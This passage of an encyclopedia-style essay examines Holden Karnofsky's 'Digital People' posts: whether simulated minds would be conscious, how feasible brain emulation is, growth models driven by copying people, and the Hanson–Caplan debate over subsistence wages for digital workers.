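# Holden Karnofsky's "Digital People": copying minds, subsistence competition and lock-in

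## What Karnofsky means by digital people, and what he assumes

Digital people are hypothetical simulated persons who exist as software and have human-level abilities and the moral standing of a human being. The term in this sense comes from the American writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea on his blog Cold Takes on 27 July 2021. His *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) describes how such beings would change the world. The companion *Digital People FAQ* explains what they are and why he thinks they could exist.

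Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He was at Open Philanthropy when he wrote the posts and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in it, according to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 80,000 Hours podcast interview.

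The main post is the third in a series, The Most Important Century, in which Karnofsky argues that this century may settle the long-run future of humanity. He reasons that advanced AI could arrive within decades and speed up science, which could then soon produce digital people or something similarly important. The words "even bigger" in the title refer to an earlier post about the Duplicator, an imaginary machine that instantly copies adults.

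Much of the post draws on *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict in detail how a society of "ems", his word for simulations of particular human brains, would work. Karnofsky takes several ideas from Hanson: digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans, managers could time a project by speeding some teams up and slowing others down, and a temporary copy could finish a task and then retire to a slow, cheap existence. He does not adopt Hanson's whole forecast, which includes wages near subsistence. He finds the book "overly specific" in many places and doubts that a real society of digital people would have much in common with the one it describes.

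### The definition

The Cold Takes FAQ explains the idea with a video game. Madden NFL 98 contains a simulated Jerry Rice, the American football player, who runs, makes catches and reacts to tackles roughly as the real Rice would. Later games simulate him better. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that designers keep making him more realistic and the game world larger, until the simulated Rice gives interviews to virtual reporters, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. The simulation would then be a digital person, with a mind that works just like Rice's. It could also act outside its virtual environment, by steering a robot or by sending real emails from a virtual desk.

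A digital person made by scanning and simulating a particular brain is a mind upload. Karnofsky concentrates on uploads because they are easiest to picture, but he uses "digital person" for any digital entity that (a) has moral value and human rights and (b) deals with its environment at least as skilfully and ingeniously as people do today. Someone who understood both properties well enough might design such a being without imitating a brain, and he thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will be quite different from present-day humans by the time they are possible, or soon after. He also allows for a future in which the two properties separate, with very capable AIs that have no experiences and conscious digital beings that have few skills. "Teams" of the two would then count as digital people for most of his purposes.

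Karnofsky predicts five effects: an explosion in productivity, social science based on comparing copies of the same person, near-total control of the environment that digital people experience, expansion into space, and lock-in, meaning a society whose rulers or ideology stay fixed. In the main post, he assumes that digital people are conscious, have human rights and can do most of what humans do. He argues for these assumptions in the FAQ.

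### Whether a simulated person would be conscious

Karnofsky holds that a sufficiently detailed and accurate simulation of a human would be as conscious as the human, and for the same reasons. He gives two thought experiments to support this.

In the first thought experiment, someone replaces a single neuron in Karnofsky's brain with an electronic device that reads the same inputs and sends the same outputs. His behaviour does not change, and it still does not change as the experimenter replaces every other neuron, one at a time. He could not have noticed his experience growing dimmer, because he might then have remarked on it, and the set-up rules out any change in what he does. Finally, the experimenter takes the network of devices out of his head and feeds it signals directly. The result is a simulation of his brain running on a computer, and he noticed no loss at any stage. This reasoning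 follows the philosopher David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). For a longer treatment, Karnofsky refers readers to a 2010 paper, part of which reappeared as Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014).

In the second thought experiment, Karnofsky asks his digital copy whether it is conscious, and the copy insists that it is, just as he would. It still insists after he shows it that it is running on a computer. If a reasoning process just like his own, with the same facts available, arrives at that belief, he sees no rational basis for calling the belief false. The argument relies on his explicit premise that consciousness, whatever it is, causes people to say they are conscious, and that this cause lies in the brain's pattern of information processing, not in its material.

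In *Digital people*, the philosopher Robert Long (2022) found the first argument much weaker than the second. He draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, who denies that the gradual replacement is possible. Besides switching, neurons take part in the diffusion of small molecules, respond to blood flow and regulate their own genes. The usual silicon substitutes would not do these things, so the person's behaviour would change as the replacements added up, contrary to the argument's premise. Godfrey-Smith's objection is about what neurons do, and it does not assume that living tissue has some special ingredient.

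Long accepts much of this but observes that Karnofsky needs a simulation rather than a replacement part. A computer could in principle also model the molecules, the blood flow and the supporting glial cells. The fading-qualia argument does not apply to such a program, because no smooth series of replacements leads to it from a living brain. Long thinks the second argument does apply, because a successful simulation is by definition functionally equivalent to the brain.

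Much therefore depends on what counts as a successful simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an *emulation*, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation in this sense. It might claim to be conscious in the diarist's own style, but Karnofsky's second argument gives no reason to believe the claim, because a different process produces the words. The argument applies only to emulations, and even then it will not persuade readers who think that experience depends on something besides information processing, because they would expect an unconscious copy to say exactly the same things.

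Karnofsky expects his view to be fairly common among philosophers, though not universal. He cites the PhilPapers Survey, a poll of professional philosophers, in which 56.5% endorsed physicalism about the mind (roughly, that the mind is wholly physical), 27.1% endorsed non-physicalism and 16.4% gave other answers. He expects the "vast majority" of the physicalists to agree that a detailed simulation would be conscious. His figures predate the second survey. *Results of 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget, 2021) announced its results three months after his posts. The second survey had 1,785 respondents from a broader population, of whom 51.9% leaned towards or accepted physicalism, against 32.1% for non-physicalism.

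The 2020 questionnaire also included questions closer to his subject. Asked about someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation, 54.2% answered that the person dies and 27.5% that the person survives. The majority answer doesn't contradict Karnofsky, because the question concerns identity. A philosopher can hold that the upload is conscious but is somebody else, and Karnofsky considers it unimportant to his argument whether a copy of him would *be* him. On machine consciousness, 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems are conscious, 26.8% rejected it, and the rest took neither side. The results give less support to his expectation about physicalists. Only 33.0% favoured functionalism, the theory that the right organisation is enough for consciousness whatever the material. Another 13.3% chose the identity theory, which equates experiences with brain states and so doesn't guarantee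 that a silicon system could have them. None of the questions about consciousness concerned a faithful emulation of a human brain, but these numbers suggest that Karnofsky's view is respectable, though many of the physicalists he expects to agree with him may not.

Much of his forecast would still hold if the copies felt nothing. They would work just as hard, and researchers could still learn about human behaviour by studying them, so the effects on productivity and social science would be nearly the same. The copies would also believe themselves conscious, as the people they simulate do, and might therefore still spread through space and found stable societies to protect what they value. Biological humans would live in a world that the copies had shaped. The copies' own lives would have less moral weight, though, and it would matter much less whether a virtual environment was a paradise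 or a torture chamber.

### What it would take to build one

The Cold Takes FAQ concedes that digital people are impossible at present and might prove impossible for good, though Karnofsky knows of no current reason to think so. He would bet on mind uploading in the end and breaks it into four steps:

- (a) neuroscientists observe and characterise the key details of what a human brain does;
- (b) programmers write software that simulates those details;
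- (c) a computer runs it;
- (d) someone supplies a good enough virtual body and environment, which could be little more than the means to talk, read and type.

He guesses that (a) is the hard part and that the hardware of 2021 might already manage (c).

The guess about hardware rests on Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which gave a best guess that 10^15 operations per second would reproduce the brain's input-output behaviour. In 2021, a computer costing about $10,000 delivered 10^14, a tenth of that. Carlsmith's high estimate was 10^22, which would require a machine costing about $1 trillion at the same price per operation. Karnofsky thinks that is probably too expensive to be worthwhile, but computing keeps getting cheaper. He also guesses that matching input-output behaviour would be enough for consciousness. If Godfrey-Smith is right about how much the chemistry matters,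 an adequate emulation could cost far more than the best guess implies.

Zanichelli and colleagues' newer figures for simulating a mouse neuron are 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on how simple the model is. Multiplying by the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives a rough estimate of 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second, which is well above Carlsmith's best guess and very far below his high one. The memory needed would be 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, as much as several thousand top-end chips of 2025 hold. So Karnofsky was probably right that computing is not the main obstacle, at least for simplified neurons, although Zanichelli and colleagues warn that memory and the links between chips now limit large simulations more than processing speed does.

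On step (a), Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only a few hundred. Complete connectomes, or maps of every neuron and synapse, existed only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. The largest volume of human brain that researchers had mapped at that resolution was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and they had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Teams have run simulations near human scale, but with simplified neurons and no human wiring diagram.

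A simulated fly shows how much behaviour wiring alone can produce. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the connectome of one adult fly into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons, kept the parameters of an earlier fly model unchanged, and connected the network to a simulated body. The virtual fly reached 95% of the 32 odour sources placed among obstacles. A scrambled network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs, reached only 18%, so the measured wiring clearly matters. But a hand-written rule calculated the turns from the difference in odour between left and right, and the network supplied only the tendency to approach or avoid. About two thirds of the cells that encode odours for learning fired in response to any smell, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly,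 until the team cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. The model also has no electrical synapses, no spontaneous activity and no neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how a circuit responds.

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, regard gaps like these as the central problem. Researchers cannot yet tell from an image of a synapse how strongly it acts. Kording and colleagues propose training a model to predict the electrical behaviour of neurons and synapses from detailed molecular images. This would require recording living tissue and then imaging the same tissue, across hundreds of types of synapse and many conditions. Such data do not exist at the necessary scale, though Kording and colleagues call the task "demanding but not intractable". *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a functional digital twin of the human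 brain at a twenty-year horizon, but a model that learns to predict brain activity need not be an emulation. A new Stanford project aims to train such a twin on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's feasibility and usefulness.

### Why he expects AI to come first

In 2021, Karnofsky thought neuroscience was nowhere near ready for mind uploading and saw no good way to forecast when it would be. Even so, he thought digital people might be developed in the next few decades, because another invention, mainly advanced AI, could dramatically speed up research of every kind, including neuroscience.

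There is now some evidence on the first half of that claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, where Karnofsky works. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.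 The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but its direction matches Karnofsky's prediction.

The implications for brain research are less clear. AI research happens largely on computers, and METR measured mostly tasks with clear answers. Some neuroscience is similar. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, which Zanichelli and colleagues attribute to faster microscopes and AI-driven reconstruction. But the data that Kording and colleagues say are missing come from experiments on living tissue, and the scale of electrical recordings has doubled only about every seven years. AI may well help design and automate those experiments, but a doubling of the pace of software research is weak evidence that AI will double their pace too.

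Long raises a different objection, about the order of events. If AI is already good enough to solve the neuroscience, it can presumably also answer phones and write memos, without the extra computation needed to simulate glial cells. People might still want uploads for immortality or social science, but he doubts that human-like digital people could compete with such AIs for ordinary work. Karnofsky's broad definition partly answers this objection, because an AI quite unlike a human would also count as a digital person if it had moral standing. If such AIs had no moral standing, the copying that drives Karnofsky's economic argument could still happen, but hardly any of the copies would be people.

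## How copying people could make growth accelerate

The economic part of the argument starts with a copying machine, which *The Duplicator* (Karnofsky, 2021) borrows from the comic *Calvin and Hobbes*, where one Calvin walks in and two identical Calvins walk out. In Karnofsky's version, anyone can make an unlimited number of adult copies of themselves, either as they are now or as they were at an earlier date, at a noticeable cost per copy. When a reader asked whether he expected such a machine to exist, he replied that it was an easier way to explain digital people or advanced AI. He draws no conclusions from the machine about biological cloning, because a clone starts life as a baby.

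Some of the gains would come from copying people who are hard to replace. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could retrain as physicists or computer scientists. The idea works less well for some of Karnofsky's other examples. Copies of Google's chief executive could work at every level of the company, but they would remember running it and might not want to be middle managers. Their memories would also start to diverge on the first day, and they could not all have the final say.

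### The loop

In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy sources and nearly everything else that goes into production) and productivity, which is how much an economy makes from a given amount of labour and capital. More people means more labour and more ideas, and ideas raise productivity. Growth models usually include these links. Karnofsky adds that higher output lets people afford more children, a link the models often omit. The larger population has more ideas, which raise output again, and the cycle repeats. Under plausible assumptions, models that include the full cycle produce accelerating growth.

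The last link broke during the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then made people richer without increasing their number, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Copying would restore the link by letting extra income increase the population again. Raising a child takes years of parents' time and energy, which money cannot easily replace, and the child takes about two decades to grow up. A copy needs only resources and can start work immediately.

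### Two worked examples

In Karnofsky's first example, a series of drawings, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, enough to support eight people. Each of those eight also has an idea, but the best ideas have already been found, so each new one multiplies output by only 1.5. Together, the eight ideas multiply output by 1.5^8, or about 25.6, which raises it from 8 units to about 205. The example is very unrealistic, since every person's idea improves the whole economy, but it shows why population matters so much when everyone can use an idea that one person has had.

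A footnote to the post contains a milder model. One hundred people produce 100 units of output a year, and every 10 units allow them to make one more copy. The 100 people also have five ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. If the number of ideas rises in proportion to the population, the first four years look like this:

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
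| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.11 | 134.6 | 16.6% |
| 4 | 135.0 | 1.18 | 158.7 | 17.8% |

The growth rate rises because more people have more ideas, and higher output per person pays for proportionally more copies. By year 16, output more than doubles in a single year. Karnofsky ran his own spreadsheet until the numbers became too large for Google Sheets. When he made the population grow only exponentially, the spreadsheet ran for about 1,000 simulated years without this problem.

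Karnofsky does not solve the model in continuous time, so this calculation adds to his. Let p be the population as a multiple of its starting size, a the output per person, and t the time in years. Copying gives dp/dt = 0.1ap, and ideas give da/dt = 0.05ap. The population therefore rises twice as fast as output per person, so p = 2a − 1. Substituting this into the second equation gives da/dt = 0.05a(2a − 1), which has the solution a = 1/(2 − e^(0.05t)). The denominator reaches zero when e^(0.05t) = 2, after ln 2/0.05, or about 13.9 years. Total output is 13 times its starting level after ten years and nearly 270 times after thirteen. It becomes infinite before the end of the fourteenth year, whereas exponential growth at any rate stays finite at every date.

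Karnofsky notes that limits on some natural resource, such as the atoms or energy in the galaxy, would eventually stop a real economy from following this curve. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century, and he thinks that before it reached those limits, a Duplicator could make it double every year or even every month.

### What software would add

The same loop applies to digital people, since anyone with the right file and a computer could copy them. The main Cold Takes post argues that their effect could be even larger, because a computer could also run them faster. A population could then do far more thinking in a year without adding members.

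Temporary copies would also make training cheaper. A digital person could make hundreds of copies of herself, have each try a different way of learning a skill, and then make many copies of whichever learned it best. The others could retire to their slow virtual life, which takes little computation per calendar year, though each year a retired copy experiences takes about as much as before. Much of the saving therefore comes from delaying the computation, ideally until computing is cheaper.

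It is not obvious why anyone would agree to be a temporary copy. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a person who orders a copy to help with a work deadline, goes to sleep, and wakes up in a hotel room as the copy. On a video call, the original asks him to write half of a report. The copy protests that he wanted to make a copy, not be one. The original offers him dinner that evening with their favourite people, and says he will then fall asleep and "wake up as the original", minus one day's memories. The original compares this to an ordinary night's sleep. If the copy still thinks of it as dying, he can do the work and retire to a slower community, where he would have to find a new job and a somewhat different social circle. He can also refuse the work and keep living at full speed as the original's twin, but then neither of them may make a temporary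 copy again.

The first offer depends on a view of personal identity that many people reject. The majority in the PhilPapers Survey who thought that uploading kills the person would probably find little comfort in the comparison with sleep. Retirement costs more but doesn't require that view, so it answers the objection better. Under the last rule in the sketch, people who refuse lose the right to make temporary copies, so over time more and more of the copies would come from people who are happy to be one. All of this assumes that somebody protects a copy's right to refuse.

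Copies would also be useful for social science, which Karnofsky thinks advances slowly because clean experiments on people are hard to run. People who meditate differ in many ways from people who don't, and a randomised trial needs many volunteers to average those differences out. A digital person could have an initially identical copy meditate for several years, perhaps at high speed, and then compare herself with the copy. Researchers could pay New Yorkers to make copies that move to Chicago, and any copy that regretted the move could replace itself with another copy of the New York version. People could also test themselves for prejudice by having copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent races or genders. Each comparison would measure the effect on only one person, so researchers would still need a varied sample to learn about people in general. But the sample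 could be much smaller, because they would no longer have to separate the effect of the treatment from differences between the people.

A growing digital population would eventually need more energy and metal than the solar system could supply. Karnofsky expects settling space to be much easier for digital people than for biological humans, since they could live anywhere a computer can run. Space settlement would postpone the physical limit on the loop and could make their numbers "staggeringly large".

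Karnofsky concedes that digital people, lacking human bodies, might be poor substitutes in jobs that need physical skill or personal contact with biological humans. He considers this a minor problem, because digital people need only produce more computers to keep the loop going. That takes raw materials, research and development, manufacturing and energy. They could do the research entirely on computers, design better solar panels, and instruct robots to do the mining and factory work. This seems right, but it makes the speed of the loop depend on how fast machines can do physical work, and some steps, such as curing the concrete for a new factory, would still take weeks even if digital engineers thought a thousand times faster than human ones.

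### Harder ideas and the historical record

Ideas might become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Karnofsky says in another footnote that for progress to speed up anyway, the population must grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. His drawings represent this rising difficulty in a simple way, with the drop from doublings to 1.5.

We can test how strict the condition is by adding a number b to his footnote model, so that each 1% rise in productivity makes further progress b% harder. With b = 1, output in the continuous version becomes infinite after 20 years instead of 14. With b = 3, it takes about 35 years. In this model, ideas becoming harder to find delays the explosion but never prevents it, because every gain in output per person also makes the population grow faster.

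The model is so robust only because it leaves out scarce resources. Suppose production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land, so that doubling the workforce multiplies output by only 2^(1−s), where s measures how much the resource matters. Growth then accelerates only if b × s is less than 1. With b = 3, s must be below one third. Diminishing returns to ideas therefore threaten Karnofsky's argument most when resources are also scarce, and space expansion matters partly because it would relieve that scarcity.

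Karnofsky also appeals to history. He thinks a model by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, in which growth accelerates, fits estimates of world output over the last 5,000 years reasonably well. Extending the model's curve would loosely imply an infinite economy sometime in the next century. Karnofsky acknowledges that people still debate whether past growth followed this pattern, but he thinks there is a case for explosive growth this century either way.

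Data from the best-measured period can't settle that debate. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones's observation that electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet didn't change the long-run rate. A defender of the loop would answer that people had fewer children as they grew richer during that time, so growth shouldn't have been expected to accelerate. Evidence for the loop therefore has to come from earlier centuries, when nobody kept national accounts. If growth jumped only once, at the Industrial Revolution, history would offer little evidence for the loop. Copying people could still create one, but Karnofsky would be relying on the models alone.

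### A few fast minds

Hardware that can run a thousand people at normal speed might instead run one person a thousand times faster. A reader of *The Duplicator* argued that the one fast person would usually be the better use of the hardware, because a thousand people must each learn about the problem and then spend time explaining things to one another. A few of these fast minds might soon find ways to enlarge their own memories or add neurons, in which case a world with billions of copies would never come about.

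Other readers doubted that the hardware would allow this. Neurons exchange signals constantly, so beyond some point the extra processors would spend most of their time waiting for data from each other. Doubling a chip's speed also more than doubles its costs. An emulation probably has a most efficient speed, but nobody can calculate it yet.

The loop would work in either case, because it needs more thinking and hardly depends on how many minds do it. A few fast minds that keep buying computers could accelerate growth about as well as billions of copies. But the number of minds matters for other parts of Karnofsky's forecast. If there were only a few, far fewer people would have lives that could go well or badly, and they could coordinate much more easily than billions could.

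### Bottlenecks

The economist Bryan Caplan dismissed such growth rates in a 2016 Econlib post on Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He wrote that the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly", because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. One commenter replied that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that ems would also conduct their politics and management at high speed. Another, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked which bottleneck could not double within a year under *any* amount of technological progress, since Caplan's post had not identified one.

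Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the objection precise. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that production needs all of them and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In their model, σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and it is below 1. If σ = 0.5 and two tasks are done in amounts x and y, output is 1/(1/x + 1/y). When x and y are both 2, output is 1. If a machine then makes x infinite, output rises only to 2, because someone still has to do the other task at the old pace.

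Jones and Tonetti calibrated a model of this kind to American data and let automation speed up the search for ideas, which creates a loop much like Karnofsky's. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. The gap between these forecasts suggests that growth depends heavily on whether the last weak links disappear. The results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

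Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of such a link. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but humans must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is a good reason to expect slow gains from an AI that can do only part of a job, but a weaker objection to digital people, who could make those decisions themselves.

Another of Jones's calculations is harder for Karnofsky to answer. Conversable Economist reports that, in one illustrative case, replacing *all* cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%, because the physical half would limit output. But this is a one-time gain for a given division between mental and physical work, and Karnofsky expects digital people to change that division by designing robots for the physical half. Whether growth explodes or only improves therefore depends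 heavily on how quickly they could build and improve those robots, which Karnofsky addresses only in principle, in his footnote about bodies.

### AI in place of digital people

Most recent economic work on the loop is about AI, and Karnofsky now often describes it in terms of AI. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he said that AI would not need to be smarter than humans to transform the world, because developers could copy systems as capable as humans, use the copies to find more efficient ways to run them, and then run more copies.

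*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) turns this into a growth model. Better efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, so it plays the same role as population growth. Without it, the number of researchers would stay fixed, and a fixed population cannot sustain even exponential growth in a model where ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a financial feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing, which makes AI more capable. A single company can run this loop on its own revenue long before the effect shows up in national statistics.

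Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once the last weak links are automated, so the two groups disagree more about how soon machines will take over the hardest tasks than about the mechanism.

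Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, put more weight on production than on research. Their most robust finding is that machines able to do all the work of making more machines would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. This supports Karnofsky's focus on digital people who can expand the supply of computers, and again implies that physical production is essential.

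None of these explosions is visible yet in the American economy. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). At that pace it would double in about 16 years. But single quarters are a poor guide, since growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the last quarter of that year. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

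Productivity is more relevant to the loop. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the same quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but by only 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The full-year figure is unremarkable, since US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. It is evidence that the AI systems of 2026 had not yet transformed the whole economy. It is much weaker evidence about digital people, because today's AI cannot yet mine the metal, build the factories and make the chips it needs to expand.

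## Whether copying would push digital people down to subsistence

Karnofsky leaves open how well the copies would live. At the end of *The Duplicator*, he writes that explosive productivity could end scarcity or bring a "dystopian race" in which people copy themselves as often as possible in the hope of taking over the population. He is more hopeful in the main post, where he suggests that digital people could be "free from material need", except for the computing that runs them.

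Server costs are a large exception. A virtual banquet would cost almost nothing, but the computers that run the guests would cost money every hour. The Cold Takes FAQ gives server costs as a reason for digital people to work. They would have to pay to keep existing after their first contract ran out, and pay more for every copy or child.

A race to copy could produce a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Karnofsky doesn't use the word "Malthusian" in *The Duplicator*, the FAQ or the body of the main post, and he never estimates a wage. But his growth loop contains the mechanism, because it turns extra output into extra people.

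Suppose 100 people on a fixed area of land produce 100 units a year, and each person needs 1 unit to keep running. An invention doubles output, so each person has 2 units, enough to run a copy as well. Because the land is fixed, four times as many people produce only twice as much. When copying has raised the population to 400, output is 400 units, four times the original, but each person is back to 1 unit. The demographic transition helped humans escape this outcome, but it could return if enough digital people used their surplus to make copies.

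### Hanson's wage argument

Robin Hanson reaches the same result through the labour market. In an interview with George Dvorsky, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he argues that once manufacturers can build computers quickly, the wage for each type of job must fall to

wage = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one worker, T is the cost of training someone for the job, and n is the number of trained copies who share the training cost. The extra pay needed to get a second capable worker to compete for the job is e. A trained worker with no competitor could charge far more.

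Suppose the hardware to run a digital accountant costs 100 a year and training the accountant costs 1,000,000. If 10,000 copies each work for one year, each has to recover 100 of the training cost, and the wage settles at about 200. If employers were paying 300, somebody could profitably supply more copies at 290, and others would undercut them until the gap had nearly closed. With a million copies, each would have to recover only 1 of the training cost, and the wage would be about 101. In both cases, the part of the wage that covers training goes to whoever funded it, which leaves the accountant about 100 to live on, enough to cover only the hardware.

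A shortage of computers would not help the accountants. If employers valued a year of accounting at 1,000, copies would compete for the few available machines until the rent reached about 900, and the machines' owners would collect the gain. So output per person can rise, as it does in Karnofsky's footnote model, while workers earn only enough to keep running. Digital people who owned computers or shares would be better off, but Hanson's argument does not predict how many would own them. He tells io9 that supply and demand explains prices but does not determine who owns what.

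Copying would also remove most of the rewards for talent. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson explains that copying could make the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others. If lawyers cost about the same as janitors, rather than more as they do today, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wages would become more equal, though wealth might not.

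Competition would also reduce leisure. Hanson calculates that a copy who works eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as a copy who also rests for sixteen hours. The copy who rests would have to be three times as productive per hour to cost the same for the same work. Hanson therefore expects most workers to be short-lived copies.

The argument assumes that enough digital people are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Very few can be enough, because a single digital accountant who accepts low pay could fill every accounting job in the world. A human who accepts low pay can fill only one job, so employers must still pay what other people demand for the rest. If 998 out of 1,000 digital accountants refused to make copies for less than 500 a year, the other two could still bid the wage down to about 200. To prevent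 this, a union would have to include nearly every capable accountant and keep them all from defecting.

### Who would be copied, and how they would live

Hanson does not think such lives would be miserable. Another Econlib post by Caplan quotes him pointing out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Poor digital people would spend much of their time working, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion, and they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Since most of their neighbours would also be poor, poverty would be less shameful than it is in rich societies.

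Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would feel better if told their child was destined for the same income as most animals in history. He also asks why the creators of digital workers wouldn't motivate them with threats of pain or death. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan objects that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan thinks their fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

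Who is right in this dispute depends on whether the workers are free to leave. Hanson's list of comforts is plausible for people who can refuse a job and choose their own virtual environment, since pleasant surroundings cost little compared with running a mind. An owner who controlled the server could take these comforts away, though low wages alone would not.

Even free workers might have little bargaining power. A commenter on *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, observes that landlords treat reliable tenants well partly because they are costly to replace. But an employer could instantly replace a digital worker with a less demanding copy of someone else. The commenter compares the workers to dairy cows in a world where cows can be photocopied.

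Caplan objects that Hanson often predicts what digital people would do from what humans usually do, yet expects nearly all of them to be copies of a tiny, hand-picked group. He asks why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, most of Hanson's detailed predictions about digital people's society would be wrong, because the population would be so unlike humans in general.

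The objection does not weaken the wage argument, because docile workaholics would ask for very little above the cost of their hardware, so wages would probably fall further. It does make their welfare harder to judge. They might be happy in a life that most of us would hate, but a lack of complaints would not show this, since they would also stay quiet if the life were bad.

Selection could continue after the first copies are made. Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI points out that digital minds could modify themselves to suit their jobs. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he suggests that they might evolve to feel more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Either could raise output, so competition wouldn't necessarily favor joy. He also cites an extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness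 doesn't help them compete.

### Why human wages are a separate question

Writing for the research institute Epoch AI in 2025, Matthew Barnett made a similar-sounding argument. He argued that AI systems able to replace human workers could multiply faster than the other inputs to production. The value of extra labour would then fall, perhaps until human wages were too low to live on.

Barnett's argument concerns human subsistence, which includes food and housing, while Hanson's concerns the subsistence of the copies, which is mostly the cost of computing. If a biological accountant needs 10,000 a year to live and her digital competitor needs 200, a wage of 200 would support only the competitor. Hanson expects wages to fall to the copies' subsistence level, which would be too low for humans to live on, and told io9 that most humans would need stocks, property or other assets to survive. But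 Barnett's conclusion doesn't require the AIs to be people. Human workers could lose their livelihoods even to AIs that felt nothing, in which case there would be no impoverished digital population to worry about.

### Requiring people to fund their copies

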